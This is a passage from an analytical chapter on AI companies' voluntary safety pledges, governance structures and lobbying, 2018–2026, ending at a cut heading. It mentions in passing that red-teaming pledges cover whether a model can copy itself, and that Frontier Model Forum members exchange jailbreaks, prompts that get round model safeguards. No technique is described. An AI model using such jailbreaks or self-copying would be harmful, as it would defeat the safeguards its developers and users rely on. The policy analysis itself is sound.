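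OpenAI went further on this point in its Charter of April 2018. It declared that its primary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid a race in which developers had no time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

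This promise is unusually demanding, since keeping it could mean giving up the company's whole business. It is also very hard to break, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. OpenAI did not invoke the clause between 2018 and 2022, but it did act on a milder passage in the Charter, which said that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

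OpenAI's structure changed more than the text of its Charter. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and in 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation with no limit on returns. Its non-profit foundation kept formal control.

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The company listed seven aims and four kinds of work it would not do. It ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google let the Maven contract lapse. In October 2018 it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. This is one of the few cases from the period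 in which a developer apparently gave up the chance of a large contract to keep a promise. The evidence is mixed, because Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications it would have needed.

In March 2019 Google appointed an outside council of eight people to advise it on applying the principles, with no power to block a project. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

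By then critics were calling this kind of activity "ethics washing", meaning the use of ethical language or committees to look responsible and keep regulation away. Ben Wagner described the danger in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019, after serving on an expert group that advised the European Commission. He said that industry had dominated the group, and that the group had softened a list of "red lines", such as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, into mere concerns.

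The motives behind ethical principles are hard to prove, but researchers can test whether the principles change behaviour. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional programmers a series of workplace dilemmas, after showing some of them a professional code of ethics. The code made no significant difference to their answers. But reading a code once is a weak intervention, and a company could do much more with its principles, such as giving a review committee the power to stop a product.

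Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board with more influence than Google's. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. The board could not block the plans, but nine of its members resigned in protest, and the company paused the project.

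Google's weapons pledge lasted until February 2025, when the company published new principles that left out the list of work it would not do. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to defence work, so dropping the pledge did not set Google apart from its main rivals. Employees and human rights groups objected, but Google could drop the pledge without their consent.

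## 2023 and 2024: what companies promised governments

Google wrote its 2018 principles, and later dropped part of them, on its own. In 2023 AI companies began making joint promises to governments. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following May President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic to discuss the risks of AI. On July 21, 2023, Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a slightly different text in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

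### The eight White House commitments

The full July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to:

1. Test their models by "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Independent experts must take part as well as staff. The tests should look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, whether a model can copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination.
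2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company must set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Only staff who need the weights for their jobs should have access.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, for example with prizes.
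5. Develop watermarks or similar methods so that people can tell when a company's system made a recording or image.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering what it can and cannot do, how the company tested it and which uses are inappropriate.
7. Prioritise research on the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about the technology.

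Some of these commitments required little of the companies. A developer would want to sell products for medicine or cyber defence even without a pledge. Tim Fist, one of the researchers who commented in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), noted that companies already had a financial reason to guard their model weights, since training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars. But according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, a White House official told reporters that some of the commitments would change what the companies were doing.

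The White House also published a simpler fact sheet, which sounds more ambitious in places. In the version in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to ensuring that users know when "content" is AI-generated, but the full commitment covers only audio and visual content. CNAS's Caleb Withers called the omission of text a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems at the time mainly produced text. He added that people can often defeat a watermark by paraphrasing or editing.

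Two other gaps matter more for safety. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text does not explain how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model. A company could run the tests, find a serious problem and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its promise. The text also does not make clear whether outside experts would see the final version or an earlier one that the company might still change.

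The other gap concerns companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to the fact sheet, the companies agreed that they should release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole", because people can easily remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. Meta had released Llama 2 that same week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Meta favoured publishing weights and most of the other signatories were more reluctant, so the joint pledge could include only what they would all accept.

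### Which models, and for how long

A scope clause narrows the commitments further. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass. This limits the promises on red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, watermarking and public reporting. The other three commitments do not depend on a particular model.

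The companies therefore promised almost nothing about the products that people were already using. As Fist observed, the clause also left out later models that only matched GPT-4 and specialised systems that lacked its breadth. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the clause covers more models as the technology improves. If it refers to the time of each release, the clause covers only a model more powerful than everything else on the market. The drafters did not specify which they meant, though the models they listed suggest July 2023.

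For the second group of companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. This was a sensible correction because a company like Cohere, which was behind OpenAI, could have released several improved models under the July wording before any of them counted. The September wording covered its next, stronger model.

The September text also added qualifications that could weaken the commitments. Companies would share information consistent with their "contractual obligations", so a confidentiality agreement with a customer might let them withhold it. They would examine the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which leaves the company to judge relevance. Some flexibility was reasonable, since several new signatories mainly used or supplied other companies' models. Wang, Huang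 and colleagues argue in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that asking such companies to protect model weights made little sense, and that commitments should match a company's place in the supply chain.

Both texts say that companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither text sets an end date or says who decides whether a new law covers the same issues. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the commitments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the companies' promises.

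The text also has no procedure for withdrawing, which can leave the public unsure whether a company still intends to keep its commitments. In early 2025 Anthropic removed the commitments from its website without announcing the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them.

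### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an association. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) describes the association's purpose as supporting safety research, identifying good practice and helping companies and governments share information. The founders could use it to keep their second commitment. Members had to develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

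The Forum has mainly supplied knowledge and drafted guidance. It has published papers on how to test models for biological and cyber dangers, and on what a company's safety framework should contain. One paper from March 2025 proposes which test results companies should publish, which they should share only with trusted experts and which they should keep private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a $12 million research fund, to which the four founders and several philanthropists contributed. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One funded project produced 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Governments and other researchers can also use them.

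The Forum is much weaker than INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate. None of its three mandates covers inspecting or punishing its members. Each of the six companies has one employee on the board, and four of those employees work in policy or public affairs. INPO, by contrast, put pressure directly on chief executives. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, well below Fist's 2023 figure for the cost of training a single frontier model.

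The Frontier Model Forum was also slow to arrange information sharing. In March 2025, 20 months after the White House commitments, its members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had since exchanged collections of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The Forum planned to try including other frontier developers. These exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot independently check their value.

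Some of the sharing also protects the members' business. In April 2026, Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reported that members were using the Forum to detect rivals, especially in China, who trained cheaper models on the outputs of American ones. Training models this way may create security risks, as the companies argue, but it also draws away their customers.

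### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that they would cooperate on the risks. Several developers also agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test future models before release, though reports differ on how many. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* counts four, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts eight that agreed to "deepen" access. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute the agreed access.

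Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul, and on May 21, 2024, they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments. More organisations had joined by February 7, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

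The Seoul text repeats all eight White House subjects as "current best practices" and adds a new duty for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company must assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them and give examples. It must also describe how it will keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if its precautions fail.

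The last and most demanding promise in this process is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot reduce the model's risks below its thresholds. This closes the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found in the White House text, because test results now affect whether a model is released. The definition of frontier AI is also a little wider. It includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so matching them is enough.

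But each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. Suppose a model could help a trained biologist, but not a beginner, make a dangerous virus. A company that set its threshold at helping trained biologists would have to fix the model or hold it back, while one that set it at helping beginners could release the model and still keep the same promise. The text asks companies to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but it doesn't require any government to approve the result.

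The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Several later used this provision to rewrite their frameworks. Some flexibility was necessary because in 2024 nobody knew how to measure many of these risks well. The provision also allows a company approaching one of its thresholds to move it, if it publicly explains why.

### Five questions to ask of a pledge

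Readers can judge how firmly a pledge binds a company by asking who must act, by when, what counts as done, who checks, and what happens if the company breaks it. The table applies these questions to two promises. In the White House text, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. In the Seoul text, they promise to publish a safety framework.

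| | Empower trust and safety teams (White House, 2023) | Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must act?** | Every signatory | Every signatory |
| **By when?** | No date | The Paris summit in February 2025 |
| **What counts as done?** | The text does not say | A public document on severe risks, with thresholds, precautions and a plan for what to do if they fail |
| **Who checks?** | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, but anyone can look for the document |
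| **What follows a breach?** | The text names no penalty | The text names no penalty |

The difference becomes clear when someone tries to assess compliance. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the White House signatories, had to invent their own test for the promise about trust and safety teams. They checked whether a company identified such a team and whether its documents indicated that the team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Another researcher could reasonably have checked the size of the team, or whether it had ever stopped a product. The same sentence of the White House text also mentions "protecting children", and Meta got credit for working with child protection organisations even though encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues doubted that commitments this broad mean much.

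The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. On the morning of the Paris summit, a journalist could visit a company's website, see whether the framework was there, and look for thresholds and the examples that the text requires. She would need expertise to judge whether the thresholds were any good.

A promise that is easy to check may matter less than one that is hard to check. Publishing a document is easy for a developer, so it has almost no reason to break a promise to do so. Holding back a finished model could cost the developer billions of dollars, and the developer may be the only one that knows the model crossed a threshold. In terms of the earlier condition for keeping a promise, a promise to withhold a model offers a larger gain from cheating and a lower chance of detection.

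The Seoul text provides some means of detecting broken promises. Companies must be open about how they carry out their promises, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details privately with trusted bodies, including their home governments, as appropriate. They must also explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in checking that they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsider is involved.

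Neither text names a penalty, though American law might supply one. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the White House commitments. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the signatories had repeated their promises in public. This is plausible for a specific promise, such as publishing a report on each new model. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "commit generally" to something. The agency would also have to find the breach and decide that it was worth a lawsuit.

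### What supporters and critics said at the time

The Biden administration defended the commitments mainly as a way to act quickly while it worked on something stronger. The July text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In September the White House described them as a bridge to government action. *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI* (Bartz, 2023) quotes a statement that the President's policy was to "move fast – very fast". Biden told executives at the White House that the commitments were "real" and "concrete", but that managing the risks would take new laws and oversight.

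Supporters also saw the pledges as a draft for those laws. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the company's Anna Makanju said the pledges gave policymakers specific practices to consider. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes people with similar hopes for the Seoul commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

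There were good practical reasons to start with the companies. Fist noted that the first seven signatories included most of the companies with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems, so a small meeting could reach nearly the whole industry. Ee and O'Brien added that government endorsement might ease fears that competition law would stop rivals from cooperating on safety.

Many critics accepted the goals but saw no means of enforcing them. The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) pointed out that the White House had not said who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The privacy group EPIC made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called on Congress and federal regulators to set enforceable rules. James Steyer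 of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, told the Associated Press that many technology companies had not kept earlier voluntary pledges.

*How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) proposed improving the pledges without waiting for Congress, through deadlines, independent audits and penalties that companies would agree with civil society groups. The White House had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, but the text left companies to decide when to consult civil society. The Seoul commitments later included a deadline for the frameworks, but no audit requirement or penalty.

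In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender said the government should regulate in the public interest instead of negotiating compromises with the companies. She said the commitments' vague wording might reflect what the companies had been willing to accept. Her criticism of the text is fair, though she also acknowledged that a divided Congress limited what the White House could do directly.

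Another concern was how much influence the companies would have over any later rules. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) described the Frontier Model Forum as a possible AI lobby that meant to help write new rules. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded".

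## 2023 and 2024: companies as advisers on their own regulation

On May 16, 2023, two months before the White House commitments, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for something much stricter. He said he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He was less definite in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), where he said the government "should consider" licensing or registration above a "crucial threshold", together with tests before release. He did not specify the threshold.

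Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international body, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could demand audits and restrict the use of the most powerful systems. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what such a body might later require. The strict rules would cover only systems that nobody had yet built. They exempted everything below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits, including the products OpenAI was selling, because the risks of existing systems seemed to them comparable to those of other internet technologies.

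### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

The European Union was then writing its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and puts the heaviest duties on those it calls "high risk". For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained records of the company's lobbying through freedom of information requests. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high risk in themselves. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the main burden should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task.

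OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It said that labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check. It also wanted to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. This was a sensible request, since a delay could leave users exposed to a known fault.

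The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models". Daniel Leufer of Access Now summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company boasted of its precautions but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

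The paper contrasts with Altman's testimony, but less than it first appears to. OpenAI wrote it eight months before the Senate hearing, when its models were weaker, and in both the paper and the testimony it wanted to spare existing systems. Perrigo's documents also cannot show how much OpenAI's paper mattered, because larger companies were asking for similar changes.

Lobbying over the Act continued into the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, through codes of conduct. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had become an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites his move as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. The proposal failed, and the final Act put binding duties on providers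 of general-purpose models.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety and security protocol describing how they would test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and how they would prevent such harm. The final version also required outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue.

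These protocols were much like the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul that May. For developers, supporting the bill therefore meant accepting one of their own promises as law. Wiener said the state could not rely on promises because nobody knew who would run the companies in five years, or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

The companies' positions in the table come from their letters, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, and KQED. Elon Musk's position comes from Fortune (2024).

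| Company | Position | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | National security and competitiveness require federal rules |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | California would become a poor place to develop AI |
| Meta | Expressed "concerns" | Fear of liability would discourage developers from releasing open models |
| Microsoft | None | Preferred federal legislation |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Companies should be honest about their safety plans, but the state should not dictate them |
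| xAI (through its owner, Musk) | In favour | Government should regulate AI like any other product that endangers the public |

Company letters are only part of the evidence. Before OpenAI published its own letter, The Nation (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Transformer rightly cautions that a member need not agree with everything its trade group does. But a company that stays neutral in public while its trade group fights a bill avoids much of the criticism it would face for opposing the bill itself. OpenAI also had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024).

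In its August 21 letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government had the expertise to deal with weapons risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was roughly right, since OpenAI mainly disputed which level of government should act.

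That position was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had also asked for federal regulation. But the three bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported concerned a federal safety institute, computing for researchers and AI education, and none would have required a licence. Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that the country needed sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier appearance.

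OpenAI's letter also cited the White House commitments as a sign of federal progress. A business coalition did the same in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged legislators to vote no. Companies were using the commitments as a reason to reject a binding rule, although the White House had presented them a year earlier as a first step towards such rules.

Anthropic engaged most closely with the bill's text. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) said that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it wanted to remove the proposed new regulator from the bill, partly because the regulator's staff would have no first-hand experience of building frontier models. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but the state would not judge the plan beforehand. A company would share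 liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it.

This approach deters a company only if the company thinks a catastrophe is likely enough and could pay for the damage. Alder, the invented developer in the earlier example, gains $400 million by releasing a model early and expects to lose $60 million through damage to its reputation. Suppose Alder is worth $20 billion and skipping its tests creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that bankrupts it. Liability then adds 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million to the expected cost. The total of $80 million is still less than the $400 million gain, so Alder skips the tests.

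Anthropic answered that regulators might require the wrong precautions, because nobody yet knew which ones worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product had exposed many ambiguities. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against letting a public body reject an obviously inadequate plan.

Legislators removed the new regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. They did not accept some of Anthropic's other requests, such as extending the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days. In August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It added that, without a law, nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans. According to Fortune, Anthropic declined to explicitly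 support or oppose the final bill.

Some employees went further than their employers in supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement in which current and former staff said companies could feasibly test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. People with technical knowledge were therefore not united against the bill, although the signatories were a self-selected group.

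Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also disliked applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. But he rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His stated reasons for the veto were not mainly those of the bill's opponents. The following year, Anthropic endorsed a narrower successor, SB 53.

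### How companies influence policy

Companies' lobbying letters are easy to find, but much of their influence leaves no public record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) therefore held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees, mostly in the United States, came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add others, and then said which mattered most.

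| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
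| Media capture | Influencing the press, which then influences policy | 7 |

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Lobbying that improves a law does not count, and neither does a bad law that legislators wrote without industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The interviewees were more concerned about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that kept out new competitors.

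The study helps identify channels but cannot measure their effect. The figures count the interviews in which each channel came up, so agenda-setting's count of 15 does not make it twice as powerful as status. Showing interviewees a list may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and relied partly on convenience and personal referrals. Company lobbyists might also have described the same meetings differently. The interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when a policy harms the public interest.

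Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common argument for treating companies leniently was that regulation stifles innovation. Journalists tend to report conflict and misconduct, and a news article rarely proves that a company changed public policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

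*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who lack expertise turn to companies with an interest in the answer, which can give those companies influence even when nobody behaves corruptly. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other interest groups, such as lawyers and hospitals, could also sway a central AI regulator. The fight over SB 1047 fits the claim about lobbying. Most large developers resisted the bill even though it largely exempted small ones, so they probably did not see it as protection from competition. The objection that incumbents will use regulation to shut out competitors therefore needs adjusting, because the greater danger in this case was that they would keep the rules weak.

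### Lobbying and campaign money

The newer developers quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying, according to their disclosures. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3.1 million. Meta reported more than $26 million in 2025, although its total covers many subjects besides AI. These figures leave out most state lobbying, as well as grants to researchers and think tanks.

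Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts), started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally. It favours a single national framework over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on frontier models. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and had put $65 million into them by February 2026.

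That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Developers were funding both sides of the argument, so they can't fairly be called a single lobby. But a voter who wants strict regulation might still be uneasy that a company is helping to elect the people who will regulate it.

### OpenAI's board

Some developers said their own structure would protect the public even without regulation. Altman told the Senate that a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, that binding commitments capped investors' profits, and that most directors were independent and held no shares. The directors had a duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

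On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

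The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. OpenAI's value depended on its staff and on Microsoft's computers, and it could have lost both. The board also weakened its case by failing to explain its decision, so the episode doesn't prove that a well-explained dismissal would have failed too.

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to build effective regulation. They accused Altman of behaviour that had undermined the board's oversight, and said that senior leaders had privately told them of a "toxic culture of lying". They also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies, and said that policymakers should act independently of the leading developers.

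Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the new board, replied in the same magazine that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. They had found Altman "highly forthcoming", and they too supported effective regulation. The law firm also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Its full report remained private, so outsiders could not check either account of him. Toner and McCauley's main point depends less on Altman's character than on how quickly employees and investors reversed the board's decision.

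In October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring that removed its cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, won concessions before they let the plan proceed. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt a model's release. These are stronger written protections than most companies have. But almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. The attorneys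 general could intervene because OpenAI had begun as a charity, which most of its rivals had not.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave the job of protecting its mission to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As Anthropic described it in September 2023, the Trust's trustees hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and their number was to grow in stages to a majority. Directors elected by the Trust became a majority in April 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

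The trustees influence the company only through the directors they choose, who may later disagree with them. The trustees do not run the company or approve its models. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Critics answered that shareholders might use this power exactly when the Trust became inconvenient, and that Anthropic had not published the required percentages.

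In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market debut ever. A listing does not by itself remove the Trust's power to elect directors, but it adds to the financial pressure not to delay a product.

The listing also makes it easier to take the directors to court. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over that balance. In a private company they need at least 2 percent of the shares, while in a listed company they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's value of roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, 2 percent would have been $35 billion. A small group of shareholders could now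 bring a case, whether they care about safety or want more profit.

### The "right to warn"

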